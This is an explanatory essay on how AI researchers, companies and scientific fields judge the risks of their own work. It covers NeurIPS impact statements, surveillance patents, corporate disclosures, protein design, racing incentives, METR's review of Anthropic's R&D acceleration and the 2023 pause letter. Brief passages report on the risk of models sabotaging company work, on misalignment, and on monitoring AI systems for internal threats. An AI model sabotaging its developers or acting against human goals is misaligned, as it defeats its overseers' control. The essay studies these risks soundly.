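Authors had several reasons to write little. NeurIPS announced the requirement when much of the work was already well advanced, and it gave little guidance. In a survey of 50 researchers that Ashurst and colleagues cite, the vast majority had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one. The conference also gave mixed signals about rejection. It stated in its FAQ that it would not reject a paper solely because of the impact statement, but in the call for papers it reserved the right to reject papers on ethical grounds. A cautious author could easily conclude that it was safer not to dwell on harm. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that other authors confused the requirement with the impact sections of grant applications, where researchers are supposed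 to advertise benefits.

The strongest sign that researchers' silence about risks depends on whether they have to discuss them comes from papers with no such requirement. Birhane and colleagues (2022) studied the values expressed in 100 highly cited machine-learning papers. An early version of their study, quoted by Nanayakkara and colleagues, reports that "overt consideration of societal benefits or harms is extremely rare". Performance appeared as a value in 87% of the papers, according to *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022). The thesis *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), which discusses the same kind of analysis, notes that the coders read only the important sections of each paper, so they could have missed remarks about harm elsewhere.

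In the NeurIPS statements, by contrast, 80% of authors used at least one synonym for "negative". Some of them presumably did so without describing any harm, and highly cited papers are not typical. Still, the difference is too large to be explained by a sudden change in researchers' views. Many researchers can evidently think of possible harms when asked. Computer scientists interviewed by Do and colleagues also found they could do so when a conference required a statement. If a paper doesn't mention harm, that is therefore very weak evidence that its authors thought it harmless.

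### From statement to checklist

NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after a year. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), the conference's programme chairs, explain in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. The chairs replaced the statement with a list of questions, including whether the authors had discussed any potential negative effects on society. Authors could answer "no" without risking rejection for it, and the chairs told reviewers to reward candour.

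However, discussions of harm now had to fit within the page limit. The chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to use the space for societal impact, but as Ashurst and colleagues point out, authors could fill the extra page with something else. They now had to weigh a paragraph about misuse against another experiment, and reviewers mostly base their decisions on the experiments. Authors could also put the discussion anywhere in the paper, which makes it harder for outsiders to study.

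The guidance has become more lenient towards theoretical work. In 2022, NeurIPS expected many papers to be foundational but added that "being foundational does not imply that research has no societal impacts". That clause is missing from the guidelines printed with *A Theory of Machine Learning* (2024) and *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), which only ask authors to point out any direct path to harmful applications. *A Theory of Machine Learning* marks the question as not applicable because work so abstract is unlikely to have any societal impact, "whether positive or negative". This is probably true of the paper, but a great many authors could give the same answer.

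NeurIPS still requires authors to complete the checklist. In its handbook for authors and reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) does not require an impact section but still expects authors to consider negative effects, within a limit of nine pages. It also refuses research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. In separate guidelines for its evaluations and datasets track, NeurIPS tells reviewers that authors should be "rewarded rather than punished" for openness about harm. Since 2025, EMNLP, a major conference on natural language processing, has published authors' completed checklists with their papers, as ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*. Publication may make authors more careful in their answers, or more guarded.

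### Computer-vision papers and surveillance patents

For most papers, there is no later evidence of whether their authors judged the risks correctly. Patents provide some, because they cite the research they draw on. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri, Agnew and Owens (2023) used patents to trace three decades of research on computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images and video. *Nature* published a later version in 2025. The team analysed more than 19,000 papers and 23,000 patents that cited them, according to *Big Brother IS watching you!*, Scimex's summary for journalists.

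The researchers also read a random subset of 100 papers and patents and classified by hand the kind of data each technology extracted. According to Nature Asia, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people, for example by recognising faces, following people as they shopped or analysing homes and offices. Kalluri and colleagues counted more than 11,000 surveillance patents in the full collection. The number of papers that led to such patents grew more than fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s.

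The fivefold rise could simply reflect growth in the field, so it does not show that vision research became more devoted to surveillance. The share of patents that involve surveillance also depends on how surveillance is defined. The 11,000 surveillance patents are slightly under half of the 23,000, while 86% of the patents coded by hand extracted data about people. That broader category would include uses few people would call surveillance, such as a car detecting pedestrians.

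The study is relevant to how researchers judge their own work because it examined the wording of their papers. Kalluri and colleagues found that authors often obscured the connection with surveillance, for instance by calling people "objects". Myra Cheng, one of the researchers, told 404 Media, in *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, that this makes it easier to separate a method from its consequences for people. That is plausible, but "object detection" is also the standard name for finding anything in an image, such as a cat or a bicycle. A doctoral student who uses the phrase may be following convention rather than hiding something, even from themselves. The papers show that authors used neutral language, but only interviews could establish what they had in mind.

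When NeurIPS asked researchers about the impacts of their work in 2020, vision researchers wrote statements averaging 166 words, close to the conference average. Natural language researchers averaged 223 words, even excluding the GPT-3 paper. Across all 1,898 statements, the word "surveillance" appeared 79 times, so at most about 4% contained it, while "medical" appeared 238 times. Most of the statements came from outside vision research, so these counts don't measure how many vision researchers ignored surveillance, but they suggest that medicine came to mind more easily.

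### What a patent proves

A patent that cites a paper is evidence that someone saw a connection between the research and an invention, but it doesn't prove that anyone built the invention, sold it or used it on the public. Companies patent many things they never make, and they often list every use they can think of to broaden their claims. The Oxford Internet Institute is careful in *Wake up call for AI* (2025) to say only that most of the patents "can be used in surveillance technologies".

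Patent applicants cite earlier work as background or to explain how their invention differs from it, and patent examiners can add citations of their own. A citation therefore doesn't prove that the paper was necessary. Without the paper, the applicant might have cited another one and built the same product.

Patents can also understate later use. An intelligence agency that adapts a published method has no reason to patent it, and neither does a company that prefers to keep its system secret. The finding that most papers with patents led to surveillance patents leaves out papers with no patents, some of which governments may have used.

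The patents support only a limited conclusion about how accurately researchers judge their own work. The record of the whole field contradicts a vision researcher who says that nobody would use work like theirs for surveillance, though one who says that their own paper made no difference may be right. Surveillance is also not always harmful. People use it to find missing children and guard airports, so a researcher could expect this use and approve of it.

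### What the largest companies disclose

Companies write about AI risk in annual reports, ethics principles and similar documents. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined 539 such documents from 200 companies: the 100 largest in the world by market value and 100 drawn at random from the next 900. They used a language model and human reviewers to record which of the 24 risks in the MIT repository each company acknowledged, then compared the results with 272 experts' ratings of the same risks in the companion study.

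Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risks at all. For the largest 1,000, the estimate is 62%. These are some of the most and least acknowledged risks:

| Risk | Share of the 100 largest companies |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% |
| Dangerous capabilities (abilities that could enable mass harm) | 4% |
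| Misalignment (AI that acts against human goals or values) | 2% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing to release AI at the expense of safety) | 0% |
| Concentration of power | 0% |

The experts ranked dangerous capabilities, racing and concentrated power among the five most severe risks up to 2030. Across all the risks with usable ratings, severity was not clearly related to acknowledgement by companies (the correlation was −0.16, which could easily be chance). Companies were somewhat more likely to acknowledge a risk if the experts thought their sector was vulnerable to it, but even companies in sectors rated extremely vulnerable to a risk left it out 77% of the time.

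Companies were apparently no more likely to acknowledge a risk when the experts considered them more responsible for dealing with it. The experts had rated each kind of company's responsibility for each risk from 1 to 5. Companies that use AI in their products or operations scored 4.7 for harm from AI systems interacting with one another, but only 1% of them acknowledged it. Of the 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged discrimination but only two acknowledged misalignment, which developers are unusually well placed to deal with.

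However, the experts' ratings are forecasts, and the companies' disclosures match the record of past harm more closely. Discrimination and fraud are among the risks companies acknowledge most, and both are common in the AI Incident Database. Companies may be describing harms that have already happened rather than those experts expect. They can also reasonably omit some risks. A food manufacturer that uses AI to plan deliveries, for example, has little reason to discuss an AI race. That reasoning does not apply to the 13 developers, but none of them mentioned an AI race either.

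Saeri and colleagues counted any public statement in which a company recognised that a risk exists or is relevant, even if the risk didn't come from the company's own AI. A bank that warns about criminals using AI to cheat its customers therefore counts as acknowledging fraud. Two of the three most acknowledged risks, cyberattacks and fraud, are things that outsiders can do to a company. Companies may mention them because annual reports are meant to warn investors about anything that might cost the company money, including crime, though this could also be another example of people attributing the danger to others.

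The same purpose helps explain the two zeros. A company that wrote that it was racing its competitors at the expense of safety, or that its AI gave it too much power, would give evidence to regulators and to anyone who wanted to sue it. Its managers might believe either statement and never publish it. They might also publish a risk without doing anything about it, or act on a risk without naming it. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 described measures against AI risks and 68 acknowledged a specific risk, so at least three described measures without acknowledging a specific risk.

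Saeri and colleagues sampled only publicly listed companies, so their results leave out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, which develop some of the most capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their own risk reports.

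## Cases from drug design, protein design and the largest AI companies

Individual cases sometimes show how people judged the risks of their own work and what changed that judgement, which surveys and published documents seldom do. A small drug-design company had never considered that its software could do harm. A group of protein designers did consider the possible harm from their work, and decided that the benefits were far greater. The leaders of some of the largest AI companies say that their technology could be catastrophic, but still build it. These cases show that such ways of thinking exist and how they work, but not how common they are, because people mostly write about striking cases.

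### A drug-design team that had never considered misuse

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals is a small American company that uses machine learning to look for new drugs. In 2021, the organisers of Spiez Convergence, a Swiss conference on security threats from new biology and chemistry, invited it to speak about the misuse of AI. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) admit in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* that the company's researchers had never thought about how somebody might misuse their tools, even during projects on Ebola and neurotoxins. The researchers had been vaguely aware of security concerns about germs and toxic chemicals, but assumed that these did not apply to people who worked mainly on computers.

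To prepare for the conference, they used a computer to explore how someone could misuse their software. The exercise began as a thought experiment, and the results convinced them that the danger was real.

The researchers had never estimated the risk or looked at their work from the point of view of someone who wanted to hurt people. They already had most of the relevant knowledge, since making safe drugs requires knowing a good deal about toxicity. Vanity, money or a belief in the division of moral labour could have kept them from looking, but the oversight can be explained without them. The researchers are probably not unusual, since the American life scientists whom Greene and colleagues surveyed seldom considered misuse.

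Other speakers at the conference series seem to have had similar experiences. According to *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, the question "What harm could your research do?" led many participants to rethink their research. Dual use is often not obvious to researchers, who start their projects with beneficial results in mind.

The drug designers' view of their responsibilities changed too. Justin Hendrix of Tech Policy Press reports that they called for an industry code of conduct and more ethics training for science and computing students. They also briefed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

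Urbina and colleagues suspected that other companies had also overlooked misuse. They asked of the many hundreds that use AI to design drugs, "How many of them have even considered repurposing, or misuse, possibilities?" One company's experience can't answer that question, especially since a company that had worried about misuse from the start would have had no such story to publish.

The case also does not show that their new view was more accurate than the old one. They worked only on a computer, and anyone who wanted to use such a design as a weapon would still have to make the substance. People can be too alarmed by a danger they have just discovered. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* gives the example of 3D printing. Some feared it would let people make equipment for chemical or biological weapons without breaking export controls, but so far the technology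 has not developed that way.

The account was also written after the fact, and only two of its four authors worked for the company. One of the others came from the Swiss government laboratory behind the conference, so he may have had some interest in showing that the invitation made a difference. Still, the company's researchers had no obvious reason to invent such an embarrassing oversight.

### Protein designers weigh benefits against harm

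AI can now help scientists design proteins that do not exist in nature. In October 2023, the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held a summit on the safety of this research. The discussions led to a public statement, *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024). Its signatories judged that the benefits of current AI technologies in their field "far outweigh" the potential for harm.

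Here a whole field judged its own work, and it carefully limited that judgement to the tools available in March 2024. The signatories expected further advances and wrote that these might call for a new, proactive approach to managing risk.

A field whose benefits outweigh its harms may still need safeguards. Suppose protein design will do 1,000 units of good and 10 units of harm. A safeguard that gives up one unit of good to prevent five units of harm is still worth adopting. The signatories evidently accepted this, since they went on to make specific commitments.

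The signatories promised to use AI for the benefit of society and to avoid research "likely to cause overall harm or enable misuse of our technologies", UW Medicine reports in *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*. The condition about misuse is much stricter than the one about overall harm. A scientist who believes that the field's benefits far outweigh its harms will seldom conclude that a project causes overall harm. But almost any powerful tool could enable some misuse, so anyone who took the misuse condition literally would have to give up a lot of useful research. The signatories presumably meant something in between, and each of them has to decide how strictly to apply the promise.

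Other commitments leave less to personal judgement. According to the Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science*, signatories must report worrying research practices and buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for biosecurity risks. Scientists use this DNA to produce the proteins they have designed. The Decoder reports that the signatories argued that DNA manufacture is a key checkpoint because a protein designed on a computer can do no harm until somebody makes it. They also generally favoured open access to AI tools, but wanted restrictions on systems that pose unresolved risks.

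The commitment on DNA is the easiest for an outsider to check, because a laboratory can show its purchase records. Its direct effect on misuse is limited, since it doesn't bind criminals, who can look for a supplier that doesn't screen orders. It could still help if more suppliers start screening to win business from well-known laboratories.

More than 100 senior scientists from over 20 countries signed at first, and the number later rose to over 170. All lead research teams. They include the institute's director, David Baker, who won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computational protein design, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. DailyAI reports that when LeCun signed, he recommended that governments control the machines that synthesise proteins, "not the AI research itself". He was attributing the danger to other people's equipment, though he may have been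 right that the equipment is the best place to stop an attack.

Researchers at Google DeepMind, which built the protein-structure model AlphaFold, were not among the early signatories. The company told GeekWire that it was committed to responsible development under Google's AI principles and that it had consulted widely before releasing AlphaFold. The absence of its researchers therefore doesn't show that the company was less concerned.

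### Whether to trust the specialists

Protein designers know better than almost anyone what their software can't do. They have seen designs that looked perfect on screen fail in the laboratory. An outsider who reads only about the successes could easily overestimate the danger.

Some specialists with less of a stake in these tools have also been sceptical. *Virologist Opinions* reports interviews from 2025 in which virologists often doubted that AI would help anyone design worse pathogens. They argued that nature is better at this than people are, and that scientists can't do it routinely. Some also saw little reason for an attacker to use AI when deadly biological alternatives already exist.

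But virologists are not necessarily experts on AI. Several supported their doubts with stories of AI giving them wrong or incomplete answers, which may not be a good guide to how well specialised design tools work. Some said they should be using AI more. They also expected the tools to improve, so even the sceptics did not claim that the risk would stay low.

The protein designers were experts, but they also had a conflict of interest, because they lead laboratories whose funding and reputation depend on the technology they were judging. They may also know a lot about proteins but little about how terrorists choose weapons or how well DNA suppliers screen their orders. Most of the people an error would harm are outside the field, and they might reasonably want a say in how much risk is acceptable, even if the specialists have estimated it correctly.

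Since 2024, the field has brought in more of these outside perspectives. Rosetta Commons (2025), a community of scientists who develop protein-modelling software, used two meetings and a survey to prepare a comment for a government consultation on chemical and biological AI models. In January 2025, protein designers met biosecurity policy experts to build on the statement. Their recommendations, published as *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*, include DNA screening that can handle AI-designed sequences and better assessment of risks and benefits.

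By June 2026, *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* had found significant dual-use concerns in current biological models, because a model that helps scientists design treatments can also help somebody make a virus more dangerous. It proposes that reviewers weigh risks and benefits early in a project ("upstream"). That would help researchers who otherwise don't consider misuse until they write up their results.

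The newer concerns are partly about newer models and are not recorded harms, so they don't prove that the protein designers were wrong in 2024. But the field moves so fast that a judgement about "current" tools is soon out of date. People who remember only that the benefits far outweigh the harm may go on applying that judgement to tools the signatories never assessed.

### Why companies that expect danger keep building

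Leaders of several frontier companies acknowledge that their own work could be harmful. Some of them signed the 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In June 2026, Anthropic warned that its path could eventually leave people unable to control AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. It wanted the world to keep the option of slowing or pausing development. It also disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase.

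The companies' best-known justification is that a careful developer should stay at the frontier. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because arguing for safety and good policy would not be enough. Anthropic makes a similar case in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, where it calls its position "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming anyway, Anthropic argues, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

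The argument works only if others will build powerful AI whether or not this company does, and if the company is more careful than whoever would take its place. Being among the leading developers must also let it do something useful that it couldn't do otherwise, such as study the most capable models or influence how governments regulate them. And its presence must not speed up its rivals so much that the extra danger cancels out the benefit.

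Frontier companies have evidence that nobody else has. For example, only a company that trains the most capable models can tell the public how much those models are speeding up its research. The risk of speeding up rivals is also real, and Anthropic evidently takes it seriously, because it has withheld information on the grounds that other developers could use it to go faster.

Each company claims to be more careful than the others, and people often get this kind of judgement about their own work wrong. OpenAI's charter contained an unusual safeguard against this bias. The company promised to stop competing with any careful, well-intentioned project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. But OpenAI would have had to decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough, and a company that entered the race because it distrusted the others is unlikely to judge them generously.

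Critics also doubt that safety is the companies' main reason for staying ahead. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) analysed the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. As he reads it, the business plan centres on AI that helps build its successors, and the company says it will lose to its rivals without this. He thinks Anthropic plays down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. In a later essay, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz points out that the companies could choose to stop.

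A company would try to stay ahead in AI whether it mainly wanted to make AI safe or to make money, so its position in the race doesn't show which motive is stronger. Giving up its lead for safety would be stronger evidence. In August 2026, Anthropic said it did not plan to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than its best public one, but it was not slowing development broadly (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). A company that withholds a model gives up sales, but its staff can still use the model to develop the next one.

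Anthropic says it can't usefully slow down alone. In its safety policy, it separates what it will do itself from stricter measures it recommends to the whole industry, and writes of the stricter measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In September 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. According to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, Amodei and leaders of other companies have also asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development.

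### Two companies that each think they are safer

Suppose that only two companies, A and B, could build a very powerful AI. Each puts the chance of disaster at 5% if it leads and 15% if its rival leads. If both compete, each has an even chance of leading, so each puts the overall risk halfway between the two figures:

| Who keeps building | Risk according to A | Risk according to B |
|---|---|---|
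| Only A | 5% | 15% |
| Only B | 15% | 5% |
| Both | 10% | 10% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% |

A thinks that if B is going to build the AI anyway, it can cut the risk from 15% to 10% by competing. B thinks the same about A. Each has a reason to race that has nothing to do with profit, but they can't both be right about who is safer. If A is right, B is increasing the risk by taking part. They could also both be wrong, because if the risk is really 10% whoever leads, neither company reduces it by competing.

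The race itself may make both companies less careful. If skipping tests to save time adds 3 percentage points to the risk, the total is 13%. That is still less than 15%, so each company still thinks it should compete. If it adds 6 points, the total is 16%, and by its own figures A would do better to drop out, even though it distrusts its rival.

More generally, let *p* be A's chance of leading if it competes, and let *r* be the points of risk that the race adds. A then puts the risk at 5*p* + 15(1 − *p*) + *r* = 15 − 10*p* + *r*, which is less than 15 only if *r* is less than 10*p*. A company with an even chance of leading can therefore accept up to 5 extra points, while one with a 20% chance can accept only 2. On these assumptions, the company that is furthest behind has the weakest safety argument for staying in the race.

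The calculation assumes that B will stop hurrying if A leaves. If a third company is also racing, B will still have to hurry, and leaving will look worse to A. The companies' argument is therefore stronger in reality, where there are more than two of them.

A's decision depends on the gap between its risk estimates for the two companies, not on how dangerous AI is overall. If A's estimates were 45% and 55% instead of 5% and 15%, competing would still seem to cut the risk by five points. A leader can therefore become far more worried about AI without finding a new reason to leave the race. This may be why some of the people who give the most alarming warnings keep building AI.

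Both companies would prefer the last row of the table if they cared only about avoiding disaster. This fits their leaders' support for an industry-wide slowdown. But if A thinks the benefits or profits of AI are worth a 5% risk, it will be tempted to continue after B has stopped. B knows this, so it will want proof that A has stopped too.

### An outside check on Anthropic's risk report

Outsiders can rarely test a frontier AI company's claims about itself, because the company holds the evidence. In 2026, Anthropic gave an unusual amount of that evidence to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models.

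METR had already reviewed some of Anthropic's earlier reports and agreed with one assessment of the risk that models would sabotage the company's work. But in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR was not satisfied that Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion in the February 2026 risk report. It noted how hard it is to get accurate answers from surveys like the one Anthropic used, and objected that the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

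In its next risk report, published in August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It also discussed how much AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this speedup, which the company reaches when two conditions are both met: its models improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase.

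In the public version of the report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

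METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and thought the public version, "less than 2", understated the acceleration. The public wording was accurate, but readers couldn't tell from it whether the factor was closer to 1.2 or 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The disagreement was narrower than this may suggest. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by then, but according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that it had not.

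The case is therefore better evidence about disclosure than about bias. Anthropic's private estimate was close to METR's but differed from what the company told the public, and nobody could have discovered that difference from the public report alone.

Anthropic has also admitted to misjudging its own progress. When it first filed to sell shares, on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. Outsiders had done no better. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

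### How fast Anthropic was moving by October

In a separate study, METR tried to measure the acceleration for itself. From August to October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff examined internal data and held about 15 interviews at Anthropic. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a multiple close to 1.3 or 3.

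Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that the estimate varies a lot with the method. The main benchmark analysis gives 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. An analysis that includes other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. With uncertainty this large, deciding whether a company has passed a threshold of exactly 2 requires judgement, and Anthropic's policy leaves that judgement to Anthropic.

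In informal polls, Anthropic's staff also estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The estimate can't be compared directly with the factor of 2, which measures how fast models improve rather than how fast staff work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that researchers might have to work about ten times faster for models to improve twice as fast, because they still need computing power to test their ideas and each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold.

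### How Anthropic responded and what it withheld

Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, replied that he had reached many of the same conclusions as METR. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much". On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

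Anthropic changed its position within three months, in the direction METR had pointed. This doesn't prove that METR caused the change. Anthropic had already written on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and the company presumably knew what METR was going to publish.

At the threshold, Anthropic plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to check the records for threats from staff or AI systems. It also plans stronger security, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and external review of its risk reports, but it has not promised to stop or slow development.

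The public can check little of this for itself. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, details of what might slow the research down, and forecasts for future models. The forecasts matter most for the November announcement, because it depends on what Anthropic expects. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or how much faster it expects to go.

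The company said it made the redactions because the information could help other developers speed up. McCandlish acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. Both reasons are plausible. If the redacted material would help rivals, publishing it could make the race faster and more dangerous. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's business and spares it from criticism, and outsiders can't tell how much of the secrecy is necessary. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting a report at all, but thinks that Congress should see the full version.

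Readers therefore have to trust METR, which has some reasons to be cautious. It took no payment from Anthropic but used the company's models for free. It acknowledged that its criticism of the redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic offered one member of the team a job during talks with the company. This person declined, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. None of this suggests METR was too lenient, and it did publish an unwelcome finding.

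METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable. Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached a conclusion. The result would have helped test the claim that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, especially if other companies had agreed to the same check.

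## Why experts signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause

In March 2023, three and a half years before Amodei called on the industry to slow down, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter with a more drastic appeal. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model and probably the most capable one available. FLI wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer. If the labs did not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

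Labs and outside experts would use the six-month pause to write shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check that developers followed them. FLI also asked for new regulators, liability for harm caused by AI, ways to identify AI-generated media, and public money for safety research. It named dangers ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to "nonhuman minds" that might eventually replace people.

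Most AI research could have continued during the pause. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote that it did not want "a pause on AI development in general" and that systems already on the market could stay there. It wanted to stop the training of models "more powerful than GPT-4", which only "a very small pool of actors" could do. FLI never defined that threshold, though it suggested that the amount of computation used in training would be a good measure.

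FLI's staff wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two leading AI researchers, and the heads of several organisations that work on AI. The other signatories first learned of it when they were asked to sign. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that FLI personally approached hundreds of prominent researchers and people in industry, and had their signatures weeks before publication. By 5 May, FLI had counted 27,565 names. A few of the early ones were false, because the letter leaked onto social media and people maliciously added them.

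### Signing without expecting a pause

Struckman and Kupiec, who wrote their paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 early signatories and asked why they had signed. They received 37 contributions, 21 through interviews and the rest through online forms.

Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause, and some thought it was the wrong step. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not believe that anyone who signed expected one. Elon Musk, the letter's most famous supporter, seems not to have expected one either. *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023) reports him saying three months later that he had just wanted to put his opinion on record. Even Max Tegmark, FLI's president, told the interviewer in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023) that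 he "was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause". Tegmark thought many people were anxious about AI but afraid of looking like "Luddite scaremongers", and he wanted them to feel safe talking about it.

Some signatories disagreed with much of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. An anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics and AI laboratory in South Africa, gave a more typical explanation: "Obviously you don't agree with everything when you sign a document like this." He had weighed up the letter and found that, on average, it matched his beliefs.

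Struckman and Kupiec's best-known finding concerns the letter's warnings of catastrophe. They write, partly in the words of an anonymous respondent, "Nor did a large majority 'envision the apocalyptic scenario'" in parts of the letter. This almost certainly means that a large majority did not envision it, rather than that those who did fell short of a large majority, because they also write that only "a few" shared the letter's focus on existential risk. WIRED, in a report on the study that MIT News quotes, likewise concluded that relatively few signatories feared "a looming threat to humanity".

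But someone who does not expect a catastrophe may still think one is possible. Vardi said that "doomsday is not upon us" and declined to say whether it was coming. James Koppel, a software researcher who did worry mainly about existential risk, argued that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was enough reason not to build powerful AI. A signatory who put the chance at 5%, like the median respondent in the AI Impacts survey, could truthfully say they did not envisage an apocalypse and still want a pause for Koppel's reason.

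### Whom they wanted to reach

All the signatories who contributed thought companies were developing AI too fast and hoped the letter would make developers, regulators or the public more cautious.

Many sympathised with the developers. Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan said the companies were not trying to destroy the world but did not trust one another to stop. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave "some cover to companies for being cautious", since a manager who wanted to delay a product could now point to a thousand experts. Reiner believed companies had slowed down somewhat, though he admitted that nobody could know. Perilli doubted that people with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to create AGI would let a group of researchers get in their way.

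Others were addressing governments. "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will," said Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol. No signatory wanted to leave AI entirely to the free market, but their proposals varied widely. Perilli wanted outsiders to be able to examine training data while OpenAI and others continued their work. Koppel thought nobody could safely build a system more powerful than GPT-4. Signatories including Vardi and the MIT computer scientist Phillip Isola raised the idea of controls like those on nuclear and biological weapons.

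The public was perhaps the easiest audience to reach, because the letter needed only to attract attention. Joe Kwon, who studies how to make models behave as expected in new situations, would have been happy with that even if no pause followed. These signatories did not need a pause to consider the letter worthwhile, so their signatures are poor evidence of how many experts thought a pause was practical.

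### What worried the signatories

The signatories' most basic worry was that companies were releasing systems that nobody understood. Winfield called this "just bad engineering". Andrew Barto, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards), compared it with civil engineering, where nobody tests a new kind of bridge by letting the public drive over it. He had also warned in his textbook that a system may pursue exactly the goal its designers specify and still do something they never wanted.

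Most of the other worries were about effects on society. Barto feared that propagandists would use AI to manipulate politics, and Vardi expected phishing emails to become more common and more convincing. Rosman worried about criminals who clone a person's voice and pretend to have kidnapped them. Isola was most worried about military use and an arms race between countries. Several people thought users would become too attached to chatbots that seem human.

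Most interviewees mentioned job losses, though they disagreed about how bad these would be. Many also feared that a few companies would become too powerful. Reiner thought some were close to being more powerful than the largest nation states, and Winfield objected that these companies were making vast amounts of money from science that the public had paid for. Winfield was also angry that people who moderate disturbing content get low pay and poor psychological support. Very few signatories brought up the environment.

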